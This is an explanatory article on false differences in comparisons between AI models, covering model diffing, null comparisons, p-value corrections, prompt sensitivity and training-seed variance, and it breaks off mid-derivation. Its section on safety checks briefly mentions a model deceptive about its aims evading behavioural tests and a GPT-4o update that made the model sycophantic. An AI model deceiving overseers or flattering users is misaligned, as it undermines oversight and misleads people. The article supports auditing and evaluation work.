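# False differences in comparisons between two AI models

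## What counts as a false difference between two models

A false difference between two AI models is a reported difference that is not real in the sense claimed. Developers often compare a new release with the one it replaces, a chatbot with the raw model underneath it, or their own system with a competitor's. They may compare the models' behavior, using test scores or a written summary of how the answers differ, or they may compare the numbers inside the networks. Both kinds of comparison produce errors, which are easy to miss because two models nearly always differ somehow, so a reported difference rarely looks absurd.

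A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed arithmetic program that uses them. Given some text, the program computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights until the model predicts its training text well.

Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way from input to output. Each layer produces a long list of them for every token, and they change with the text while the weights stay fixed. When two models are trained separately, the positions in these lists don't correspond. The 512th number in one has no particular relation to the 512th in the other, so subtracting one list from the other doesn't show what changed between the models.

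Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specific body of text. Developers use it to turn a base model, which just continues whatever text it gets, into a chat model that answers questions. Most published work on comparing models' internals uses pairs in which one model was fine-tuned from the other.

A training seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained small language models with ten seeds per size, where the seed determined the initial weights and the order of the training data. A model trained with the same recipe and data but a different seed is a re-seeded copy. Changing either the initial weights or the data order is enough to make copies differ in final loss, a measure of prediction error. For a 300-million-parameter model, *Pre-training under infinite compute*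 (2025) reports a standard deviation in final loss of 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. These figures are about the same, given that each comes from five runs.

### How researchers compare models

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and it measures the share a model gets right. Without an answer key, researchers can give both models the same prompts and have a person or a third model describe how the answers differ.

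A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a concept, such as whether a film review is positive, from a model's activations. Its accuracy measures how well the concept can be predicted from the activations, but doesn't show that the model uses the concept.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent, and researchers often interpret each latent as a single concept.

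A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary trained on two models at once. In the standard design, which *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes for a base model and its fine-tuned version, the models share one list of latents, but each has its own decoder direction for every latent. The relative decoder norm is the length of one model's direction divided by the sum of both lengths. A value of 0.5 means the lengths are equal. When the value is near 0 or 1, one direction is much shorter than the other, and researchers class the latent as exclusive to the model with the longer direction.

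Model diffing looks for what changed between two models, usually in their internals, without specifying the change beforehand. Crosscoders are a tool for doing this. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares model diffing to version-control software that shows a programmer only the lines that changed.

### Three claims in one sentence

Suppose model A answers 710 of 1,000 benchmark questions correctly and model B answers 680. Saying "A is better at this" can mean three different things.

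The weakest kind of claim, a *numerical claim*, is that these two particular models score differently and would do so again on new questions of the same kind. Both models are fixed here, and only the choice of questions is random.

A *recipe claim* is the stronger claim that the gap is larger than a rerun of the same recipe would produce, so that anyone who trains by A's recipe should expect a better model. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, make the same distinction between an artifact (the single trained model) and the procedure that made it. They trained 25 copies of BERT, an early Google language model, with different random seeds and compared the original with them. On most tasks the original scored within the range of the 25. It beat all of them on one task and fell short of them on a question-answering test called SQuAD, but even those two results are weak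 evidence, since the team had to use slightly different data and settings from Google's. The problem persists in larger models, at least at the scale academics can afford. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large swings in benchmark accuracy between seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters, even with the data order held fixed. Comparing one trained model per recipe therefore gives very little support for a recipe claim.

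An *explanatory claim* identifies what the difference is and what caused it, such as that A is better *at reasoning* *because of* its new training data. A real gap can still be given the wrong label. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists this among the field's standard failures, as a mismatch between what a method measures and what the claim is about. It separates this from estimation error, which covers variation between seeds and missing statistical corrections. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared the Chinese model Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party that was exclusive to Qwen. They are careful to say this does not mean Llama lacks the concept, only that Llama has no directly matching direction for it, and they make no claim about whether deliberate training or stray data put it into Qwen.

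These distinctions matter for re-seeded copies, which are models trained identically except for the random seed. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained three such models, each with one billion parameters. The models' benchmark scores were nearly identical, but a classifier trained on their continuations of web page openings identified which model had written a text 46% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. Van der Wal and colleagues saw something similar in multiple-choice answers. Accuracy was mostly steady across seeds, but the copies' individual answers agreed only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. More training may not remove these differences. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the predictions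 of small re-seeded models diverge partway through training and never converge again.

Whether a difference is false depends on what the person reporting it claims it is. A method that tells re-seeded copies apart is correct that they differ, since both their weights and their text do. It would be a mistake, though, to take the classifier's 46% as evidence that the copies had different training data (an explanatory claim) or that two recipes produce different models (a recipe claim).

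### Null comparisons

The direct way to find out how often a method reports a false difference is to run the whole method on a pair of models that, by construction, lacks the claimed difference. This is called a null comparison, and the right pair depends on the claim.

Researchers can test for false numerical differences by comparing a model with an exact copy of itself, or by shuffling the results so that the models become interchangeable. *Measured or Real* (2026) shuffles the models' scores among the model names at random for each benchmark question, so every true gap is zero, and then counts how often the analysis still reports a gap. The procedure was designed to err in 5% of runs, and it erred in 5% to 7% on four benchmarks, which is within the noise of 200 shuffles.

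When the claim is that a training recipe caused the differences between two models, the natural control is a pair of models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds. If the method finds as much difference between these two as between the models of interest, its results are not evidence that the recipe caused the differences.

Explanatory claims are harder, because the pair should differ in ordinary ways and match only in the respect named. When the claim is that training taught a network some concept, *The Dead Salmons* recommends a network of the same design with random weights. (The title refers to a 2009 brain scan of a dead salmon that appeared to show responses to photographs of people because the statistics were uncorrected.) Comparison with a random network is a weak test, as the paper acknowledges. It rules out the possibility that any network would have given the result,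 but many other wrong explanations remain possible.

In every case the whole method has to run, including the last step, where a person or a model names the difference. A null comparison that stops at the raw scores can't detect errors in that step.

### P-values and the trouble with many tests

A null hypothesis is the assumption that there is nothing to find, for instance that two AI models are equally accurate. The American Statistical Association's 2016 guidance, which Wasserstein and Lazar introduce in *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, informally defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. In a comparison of two AI models, that statistical model normally includes the null hypothesis.

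In the 30-question gap between A and B, only the questions that exactly one model answered correctly help show which is better. If the models are equally accurate, each of those questions is equally likely to favor either one. Suppose there are 100 such questions and A wins 65 to 35. Equally accurate models would produce a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, about 0.35% of the time, so p is 0.0035. If there are instead 400 such questions and A wins 215 to 185, the gap and the headline scores are the same, but p is about 0.15.

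A p-value of 0.0035 does not mean there is a 0.35% chance that the models are equally good. The ASA statement warns against this reading, and also against taking a small p-value as a sign of a large effect, since even a tiny difference will produce a small p-value with enough data.

Researchers usually claim a difference when p is below 0.05, which gives each test a 5% chance of a false claim when no difference exists. Across 20 independent tests where no difference exists, the chance of at least one false claim is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Model diffing involves far more than 20 candidates. Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder had 131,072 latents. If someone tested each at the 5% level and the two models were the same, about 6,550 latents would falsely appear to differ.

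Statisticians commonly try to limit one of two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the chance of making at least one false claim in a set of tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false claims among all claims made, counted as zero when there are no claims. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) introduced it as a less strict alternative. If there are no real differences, the two rates are equal, because every claim is false and the false share is 100% whenever a claim is made. If some differences are real, the false discovery rate can be much lower.

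The Bonferroni correction limits the family-wise rate. A researcher divides 0.05 by the number of tests and claims only the differences whose p-value is at or below the result. The correction works whether or not the tests are independent.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give each its own limit, which is its rank divided by the number of tests, times 0.05.
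3. Start at the largest p-value and work down until one is at or below its limit.
4. Claim that difference and every one with a smaller p-value.

Here are both applied to ten made-up p-values, as if from comparing the same two models on ten benchmarks. The Bonferroni limit for each p-value is 0.05 divided by 10, or 0.005.

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Below 0.05, uncorrected | Benjamini-Hochberg | Bonferroni |
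|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | yes | yes | no |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | yes | no | no |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.030 | yes | no | no |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.035 | no | no | no |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.040 | no | no | no |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.045 | no | no | no |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.050 | no | no | no |

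Without correction, six differences pass. Working up from the bottom of the table, the first p-value to meet its Benjamini-Hochberg limit is 0.019, so four pass under that method. Two pass under Bonferroni. With Benjamini-Hochberg, a p-value can miss its own limit and still pass if a larger p-value meets its limit. For example, if the third p-value had been 0.016, it would have exceeded its limit of 0.015 but still passed because the fourth met its limit.

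The choice of correction can change a study's main finding. Benjamini and Hochberg reanalyzed a heart-attack trial whose investigators had compared two drugs on 15 outcomes and reported lower mortality with one drug (p = 0.0095). Three of the 15 differences counted as significant under the Bonferroni correction, not including mortality, while four did under Benjamini and Hochberg's new procedure, including mortality. Their proof assumes independent tests, which is unlikely to hold for latents that respond to the same text. Both corrections also require counting every test that was tried, including those left out of the write-up.

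Neither correction helps with a recipe claim or an explanatory claim. In the experiment with the three re-seeded models, the classifier's 46% accuracy was measured on test sets of 10,000 texts, so it was more than 25 standard errors above chance. No correction would or should remove that result, because the models do write differently. Only a null comparison shows that a change of seed is enough to produce it.

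### What the errors cost in a safety check

Developers already test new models for known dangers. Tests written by people cover the risks people have thought of, as Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out, and diffing might reveal a change nobody thought to test for. Anthropic's example is the April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. A diff against the previous version might have flagged this before release, but that is a conjecture, and the evidence behind it comes from open models of 8 to 20 billion parameters. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that safety measures based on behavior are not robust against a model that is deceptive about its aims, which is a reason to look at internals in particular.

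False differences make comparing models laborious. One diff can return thousands of exclusive latents that someone has to go through, and Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of theirs captured no meaningful difference in behavior. A false difference with an alarming name could delay the release of a harmless model. Misnaming a real difference could also send auditors looking in the wrong place, and the model could then be released with a dangerous change.

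Missing a real difference can do more harm than reporting a false one, because nobody follows up on something the diff never reported. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore accept extra false alarms and treat the diff as a first screen. They then test the promising latents by steering, which means strengthening or suppressing a latent while the model runs and checking whether the model's behavior changes. On that view, Bonferroni is a poor fit for the screening stage, because in the table it discards four of the six differences that pass uncorrected, and one of those four could be the sycophancy difference.

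But even in screening, too many false leads overload the confirmation stage, as Benjamini and Hochberg noted in 1995 when discussing tests of chemicals as possible drugs. An auditor who has time to steer only 50 latents from a list of 5,000 will miss most of the real differences on the list.

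## Fifteen language models compared on four benchmarks

Rewording a benchmark's instructions or reordering its answer options can change how many questions a model gets right, and some models are much more sensitive to such changes than others. In *Measured or Real*, Yifeng Li and Ziang Ni compared 15 small language models under 32 versions of the prompt to see which models' leads over others persisted across prompts.

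Most question-and-answer benchmarks still came without error bars when Miller set out the basic statistics in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Miller advised treating the questions as a sample from a larger pool, reporting a standard error, and comparing two models question by question. Li and Ni build on this advice and also consider that people compare many models at once and that the prompt could have been different.

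### Models, questions and prompts

The 15 models are open chat models from four families (Qwen, SmolLM2, Falcon3 and Llama-3.2), with 135 million to 7 billion parameters. All of them answered the 2,365 four-option test questions in ARC-Easy, which covers school science. Eleven also answered 2,365 questions each from HellaSwag (picking the likeliest continuation of a passage), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and OpenBookQA (elementary science). This gives 105 pairs of models on ARC-Easy and 55 on each of the other three benchmarks, for a total of 270.

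Li and Ni wrote four wordings of the instructions and combined each with four orders of the answer options. Every model answered every question under all 16 combinations, first with no solved examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and then with the same two solved examples before each question (two-shot). This produced more than 1.1 million answers on ARC-Easy alone. A model's answer was the option letter with the highest next-token probability, so running the same prompt again would give the same answer.

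They averaged over wordings and option orders but compared the models separately at zero-shot and two-shot. Under a rule they fixed before the analysis, a setting gets its own comparison if people name it when they report a score, as in "two-shot accuracy". People don't report accuracy "with the options in the third order", so option order counts as noise.

### The gap on each question

Take two models, A and B, and one zero-shot question. If A answers it correctly under 12 of the 16 combinations and B under 10, the gap on that question is 2/16, or 0.125. The average of these gaps over all 2,365 questions is the difference in accuracy between the models. Its standard error, which estimates how much the average would vary from one sample of questions to another, is

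standard error = (standard deviation of the per-question gaps) / √(number of questions).

Subtracting question by question helps because models tend to find the same questions hard. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two models' variances minus twice their covariance, so the more the two models agree about which questions are hard, the smaller it gets. If their scores are equally spread and correlate at 0.5, pairing halves the variance. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of only a third, which looks like an arithmetic slip. It carries over into the advice that a benchmark needs about 1,000 questions to detect a 3-point gap. Redoing the sum gives about 730.)

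Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured paired noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, a typical pair has to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level if the scores are treated as independent samples. Pairing the scores by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

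### One margin for 210 gaps

Suppose the per-question gaps have a standard deviation of 0.4. This is reasonable for a model with 80% accuracy that answers each question once, because the variance of the paired gap is about accuracy × (1 − accuracy), or 0.16, by Wang's rule of thumb. The standard error is then 0.4/√2365, or 0.82 percentage points. The margin for a single test at the 5% level is 1.96 standard errors, or 1.6 points, so a 2-point lead would count as a real difference.

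But ARC-Easy has 105 pairs in two settings, which makes 210 gaps. If all 15 models were equally good, testing each gap at the 5% level would give ten or so false leads on average. Bonferroni would replace 1.96 with 3.675. Li and Ni used a slightly less strict method called max-t:

1. Estimate from the per-question data how strongly the 210 gaps are correlated.
2. Draw 210 random numbers with those correlations, all centered on zero, as if every pair of models were tied. Do this 10,000 times.
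3. From each draw, keep only the number furthest from zero.
4. Find the value that just 5% of these extremes exceed, and use it as the multiplier for every gap.

For ARC-Easy the multiplier is 3.513, which widens the margin in the illustration from 1.6 points to 2.9, so the 2-point lead now falls within it. In return, there is about a 95% probability that all 210 intervals contain their true gaps, so a reader can pick any pair after seeing the results without further correction.

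Max-t can use a smaller multiplier than Bonferroni because the gaps depend heavily on one another. The 14 gaps between one model and each of the others determine all 105 gaps by subtraction. Still, the max-t margin is only slightly smaller, since Bonferroni's margin in the same illustration would be 3.0 points.

The real intervals were often narrower than this, because averaging over 16 prompts makes each model's score on a question less variable. Qwen2.5-1.5B led Qwen2-1.5B by 4.6 points zero-shot, with an interval from 2.7 to 6.4, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.26.

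The method assumes that an average over many questions follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, showed that this assumption is inaccurate on small benchmarks. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals for one model's accuracy contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They do not object to the method when there are thousands of questions, as there are here.

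### The verdicts

Li and Ni give each pair one of three verdicts. A lead is *certified* if the same model is ahead in both settings and both intervals exclude zero. If both intervals exclude zero but different models are ahead, the pair is a *reversal*. If either interval contains zero, the pair is *refused*, meaning that Li and Ni don't pick a winner.

| | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | MMLU | OpenBookQA | Total |
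|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 105 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 270 |
| Certified | 93 | 42 | 43 | 43 | 221 |
| Reversal | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| Refused | 7 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 33 |

The share of certified pairs is high partly because the models vary so widely in accuracy. Their ARC-Easy accuracies run from 25%, which is chance level, to 96%, and telling a 7-billion-parameter model from one that guesses requires no statistics. The uncertified pairs are the close ones, such as Qwen2-7B and Falcon3-7B, which differ by 0.1 points zero-shot and 0.3 points two-shot, in opposite directions. The models in an uncertified pair are not necessarily tied. Qwen2.5-1.5B has a clear 2.8-point lead over Falcon3-3B zero-shot, but the method does not certify the pair because the two-shot lead is only 0.4 points.

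A certified lead is an average over prompts and may not hold for every prompt. In five of the 93 certified pairs on ARC-Easy, the lead reverses under some individual prompts, so someone who tested with only one of those prompts would have picked the wrong model.

### Llama-3.2-3B against Qwen2-1.5B

On ARC-Easy, Llama-3.2-3B beats Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points zero-shot but loses to it by 16.6 points two-shot, and both gaps are far outside their margins. Li and Ni's pooled comparison, which averages the two settings, hides this reversal by showing only that Qwen2-1.5B is ahead by 6.4 points. Pooling hides 15 of the 16 reversals in this way.

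Nearly all of the change comes from Llama-3.2-3B. Its accuracy falls from 88.5% to 67.7% when the prompt includes two solved examples, while Qwen2-1.5B stays between 84% and 85%. Llama-3.2-3B is also one of the two models in 15 of the 16 reversals, so those 15 are closer to a single finding than to 15 separate ones.

A natural explanation would be that Llama-3.2-3B is bad at learning from examples. Li and Ni tested this by changing the format. In the main experiment, they had written the two examples into the same message as the question. In the new runs, they presented each example as an earlier exchange in the chat, with the question coming from the user and the letter from the assistant. They did this for four models on ARC-Easy, with the options in their original order. Averaged over the four wordings, the accuracies were:

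| | Zero-shot | Two examples, same message | Two examples, earlier chat turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.2% | 66.9% | 89.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 63.3% | 33.5% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 68.4% | 53.6% | 73.2% |
| Falcon3-3B | 86.5% | 87.8% | 88.1% |

All three models that lost accuracy when the examples were in the same message gained accuracy when the same examples came as chat turns. The effect of the examples also depends on the wording. In the main experiment, they lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by 10 to 12 points under three of the wordings and by 51 points under the fourth.

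Falcon3-3B was one of the models that overtook Llama-3.2-3B in the two-shot setting, where it led by 19.9 points. With chat turns, Llama leads by 1.4 points, so that reversal depends on the format. Li and Ni didn't rerun Qwen2-1.5B with chat turns, but it would have to gain about five points from them to match Llama.

The 16.6-point gap is real for these prompts, but it becomes a false difference when someone attributes it to Qwen2-1.5B making better use of examples. An experiment with a different format revealed this error, which more careful error bars would not have caught.

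Formatting also affects scores outside multiple-choice tests. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) compared two ways of giving a model the history of a conversation in which it had used software tools. Three Qwen models scored about 6% to 8% higher when the history came as separate chat messages than when the same information was packed into one long user message.

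### Comparing a model with itself

Li and Ni ran two null comparisons. In the first, described earlier, they shuffled the model names and got at least one false winner in 5% to 7% of runs. In the second, a simulation of 2,000 artificial benchmarks with equally good models, the rate was 4.3%.

Shuffling the model names can't reveal errors that come from the choice of prompts, because a wording that happens to suit Llama no longer favors any particular name once the names are random.

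The second null comparison does address prompts. Li and Ni took one model, randomly split its 16 combinations of wording and option order into two halves of eight, and compared the model's scores on the two halves. Any winner is false because both sets of scores come from the same model. Over 9,600 such splits, the method certified a false winner 342 times (3.6%). Pooling the two settings produced a false winner 1,797 times (18.7%), and the pooled rate reached 30.5% on OpenBookQA. This is probably because the method certifies a lead only if it appears in both settings, whereas a large shift in one setting can be enough to move a pooled average.

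More questions would not remove this error. Suppose the eight prompts in one half suit the model slightly better and raise its accuracy by 1 point in both settings. Every extra question is asked under those same prompts, so the 1-point gap stays. Only the margin shrinks. With 2,365 questions and the 2.9-point margin from the illustration, the gap would usually go unnoticed. With a hundred times as many questions the margin would be 0.29 points, and the model would beat itself almost every time. In simplified form,

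variance of the gap = (variance between questions) / (number of questions) + (variance between prompts) / (number of prompts),

and adding questions reduces just the first term.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports the same thing in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. Messing had language models judge the answers instead, and built 95% intervals from one judge and one judging prompt. The intervals did reasonably well with 100 matches. With 2,000 matches they contained the right value (the average over all the judges and prompts) only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result from that one judge and prompt.

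Differences in prompt wording often shouldn't worry someone comparing models very much. On MMLU, Messing found that prompt wording explained 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score, and accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3% across four prompts. But Messing had left out a fifth prompt, which didn't tell the models to answer with a letter, so many of the responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Counting those as wrong would have raised prompt wording's share of the variance to 70%. The result for Llama-3.2-3B with its fourth wording looks similar, in that most prompts make little difference but one causes a particular model to fail.

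The 3.6% is also not the error rate of the 221 certified leads. In the real comparison, both models answered under the same 16 prompts, and the guarantee covers their gap on exactly those prompts. In the self-comparison, the two sides had different prompts, which is closer to comparing scores from two developers' announcements. The risk is probably higher with announced scores, since each may come from one prompt instead of an average over several.

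### Wordings written after the verdicts

A certified lead is more useful if it also holds for untested prompts. Li and Ni first checked this by repeating the analysis with two of the four wordings and testing the certified leads on the other two. The direction of the lead changed in 34 of 1,324 checks (2.6%). When they held out option orders instead, it changed in 1 of 1,305.

After fixing all the verdicts, they wrote four new wordings and had all 15 models answer the ARC-Easy questions again. This is a better test because the new prompts can't have influenced the verdicts. One of the 93 certified leads failed. Qwen2.5-0.5B had been certified ahead of Llama-3.2-1B, but under the new wordings it trailed by 2.6 points zero-shot. Both models are very sensitive to the prompt, and this pair had already changed direction under some of the original wordings. All five ARC-Easy reversals appeared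 again, but the new prompts kept the examples in the same message as the question, so this doesn't show that the reversals are any less dependent on format.

Full rankings seem to carry over to new wordings far less well than comparisons between two models. Li and Ni also computed a range of possible ranks for each model. In the tests with held-out wordings, these ranges were right for all models at once in no more than two of the six possible splits on any benchmark.

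### What the method misses

Requiring a clear lead in both settings misses some real differences. To measure how many, Li and Ni simulated benchmarks with six models whose true accuracies they had set.

| True situation | Separate settings | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Same order in both settings, clear gaps | 89.5% of pairs get the right verdict | almost 100% get a winner |
| Same order in both settings, small gaps | 4.5% get the right verdict | 33.3% get a winner |
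| Opposite order in the two settings | 68.3% identified as reversals, no false winners | 64.6% get a false overall winner |

When the true gaps are small (middle row), the stricter method misses more than 95% of them. This is a concern because developers should expect small gaps when comparing a new release with the one it replaces. Pooling finds a third of the small gaps, but it also produces a false overall winner in most of the reversed pairs.

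Li and Ni suggest some compromises but have not tested them. One is to check whether the two settings disagree and pool them only if they don't. This means choosing the analysis after seeing the data, so the 5% guarantee no longer holds. Another is to add the pooled gap to the planned set of tests from the start, which keeps the guarantee but widens every margin. For two similar models, it may be better to plan a comparison of just that pair, which largely removes the multiplier for many tests.

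### Other models and other scoring pipelines

These models are very small by late-2026 standards, and the accuracy of larger ones may depend less on the prompt. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst prompts on ARC-Easy falls from 26 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 4 at 1.5 billion and 1.1 at 7 billion. But even a model that scores well can be sensitive to the prompt. Llama-3.2-3B scored 88.5% zero-shot, and its accuracy still varied by 52 points across the 32 prompts.

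Rankings also depend on the choice of questions. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, analyzed 15 models on MMLU under 100 prompts and found that rankings varied more between subjects than between prompts. Each model had a clear rank when they treated every answer as a separate observation, but when they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of possible subjects, the intervals overlapped and any of three models could have been fourth. Li and Ni treat questions as independent and used the first 2,365 eligible MMLU questions rather than a random selection, so their MMLU verdicts may not hold for the whole benchmark. There is less evidence outside multiple choice, but Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, found that rankings based on human preferences also change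 with the length and topic of the prompt.

The guarantee also doesn't cover comparisons between scoring pipelines, meaning different combinations of prompt template, example format and scoring rule. The scoring rule alone can greatly change how much rankings depend on the prompt. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) ranked four open models on ARC-Challenge, the harder companion of ARC-Easy, under 12 prompts. When they scored the models by the probability of each answer option, which is close to what Li and Ni did, the rankings from different prompts had an average correlation of only 0.30. When another language model judged whether the written answers were correct, the correlation was 0.92. Some of the prompt effects in Li and Ni's data may therefore come from scoring the models on option letters, and might disappear if the models could answer in their own words.

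For AI agents, the pipeline includes the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Messing reanalyzed 17 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, using results from six such programs. The leaderboard's own intervals did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. Once Messing accounted for the choice of program, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

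Each of Li and Ni's models comes from a single training run, so a certified lead supports a claim about the models' scores but not about their training recipes.

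## One training recipe run with several random seeds

Kirouane and Petrocheilos spent several weeks comparing training recipes using a single run of each before they measured how much a score can change when only the training seed changes (*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, 2026).

Kirouane and Petrocheilos were fine-tuning models to reason in Greek. Their main model was Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each token. They trained it with LoRA, which adds a small set of weights and trains only those. They tested it on 1,000 Greek questions, and the headline score was the average over mathematics, commonsense and logic. The original model scored 77.2, and the best of 15 fine-tuned versions scored 76.5. They blamed the training data and built five more versions of the data, but none helped.

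Then they trained three models with the same recipe, changing only the seed, which set the starting values of the LoRA weights and the order of the training data. The models always picked the most likely next token, so sampling added no randomness to their answers.

| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
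| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The scores span 7.7 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4. The two researchers had been interpreting differences between recipes that were all smaller than 7.7 points.

The three-subject average is 7.5 points lower with seed 43 than with seed 42. Logic accounts for 6.9 of those points, because the logic score is 20.6 points lower. The logic questions ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown, and the lower score may reflect more "unknown" answers rather than weaker reasoning. In one case, a change of seed cut the share of true statements that a model labeled correctly from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it answered "unknown" instead. Someone who mistook seeds 42 and 43 for two different recipes would have made a false recipe claim, and probably a false explanatory claim about logic.

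Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate that training variation is about twice the sampling error from the choice of questions. They don't show the calculation, but they seem to have divided the 7.7-point range across three runs by the 95% sampling margin of 3.4 points. That margin corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, and comparing standard deviations gives a ratio of about 2.5. Three runs are too few to estimate this ratio precisely. The 95% interval for the seed standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points, though even its lower end is above the sampling standard deviation.

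### Which conclusions survived

The rerun invalidated five conclusions that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had already written down. They had also believed that picking training examples with well-structured reasoning helped. A model trained on the 15,607 best-structured examples scored 69.5, and one trained on 15,607 random examples scored 69.0. Comparing single runs this noisy could easily miss a benefit of several points, so their conclusion that selection does nothing is too strong.

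Training on reasoning examples alone did seem to give higher accuracy than adding a second phase of ordinary conversations. A single comparison showed a gap of 6.3 points, which is within the range that changing the seed alone produced. But across all 15 fine-tuned models, the six trained on reasoning alone averaged 73.6, and the nine trained in two phases averaged 66.7. If the recipe made no difference, shuffling the labels among the 15 models would produce a gap this large only 0.08% of the time.

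The versions of the training data were not evenly spread between the two groups, which weakens this evidence. Shuffling the group labels only among models with the same data version leaves 16 possible arrangements, and the real one has the second-largest gap, for a p-value of 0.125. The result also covers only Qwen. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B the order was reversed, at 62.5 against 68.1, but each recipe was run only once.

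The effects on language were far too large to come from the choice of seed. The original Qwen model reasoned in Greek on none of the 1,000 questions, while the fine-tuned models did so on about 98%. Typical reasoning length fell from 1,010 words to between 132 and 152 across the three seeds. Other behavior was less stable, as the last column of the table shows.

### Questions, sampled answers and training runs

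A model's score can change because the test has different questions, because the model samples different answers to the same questions, or because someone retrained it with a different seed. It can also change with the prompt, as the 15-model comparison showed. An error bar that measures only one of these sources of variation does not cover the others.

| What varies | How to measure it | How to reduce it |
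|---|---|---|
| Questions | Standard error over questions | Ask more questions |
| Sampled answers | Repeat the test on the same model | Average over repeats |
| Training seed | Retrain the model | Average over training runs |

Chatbots usually choose each token at random, roughly in proportion to its probability, so a model's answers differ between runs. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports results for nine models on three mathematics tests, with 20 seeds each. These seeds controlled the sampling of answers, not training. The scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. The variation was largest on small tests such as AIME'24, where one more correct answer out of 30 raises the score by 3.3 points.

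The 15 points at the top of that range is probably the distance between the best and worst runs, not a standard deviation. If the model answers each question independently, the standard deviation on 30 questions can't exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. The variation is still large enough to create false differences. Several published methods for improving a 1.5-billion-parameter model reported gains that fell within the range of scores the unimproved model got from different answer seeds. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs, which divides the standard deviation due to answer seeds by about three.

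Repeating a test on the same questions doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of questions. Wang gives the example of two models that always give the same answer to the same question and get 50 and 52 out of 100 true-or-false questions right. A thousand repeats would give 50 and 52 every time, but a new set of 100 questions would typically move each score by about 5.

In *From tests to effect sizes*, Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025) measured how much scores on a reading-comprehension test in several languages varied with the choice of questions and with the sampling of answers. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation within a language averaged 0.95 points from the choice of questions, 0.74 from sampled answers, and 1.21 from both combined. Error bars based only on repeated answers would have been about 40% too narrow.

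Training variation can be smaller than in the Greek experiment. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (June 2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different initial weights and the same data order. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.21 points on HellaSwag and 0.57 on MMLU. They describe seed variation as generally well below the 95% sampling margin, which is about twice the sampling standard deviation. When both are measured as standard deviations, seed variation exceeds sampling variation on 5 of their 14 benchmarks, including MMLU (0.57 against 0.37).

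### The smallest difference that two single runs can support

Suppose someone trains one model with each of two recipes and tests both on the same questions. Let σ be the standard deviation of the score across training seeds, and assume it is the same for both recipes. The two runs are independent, so their variances add:

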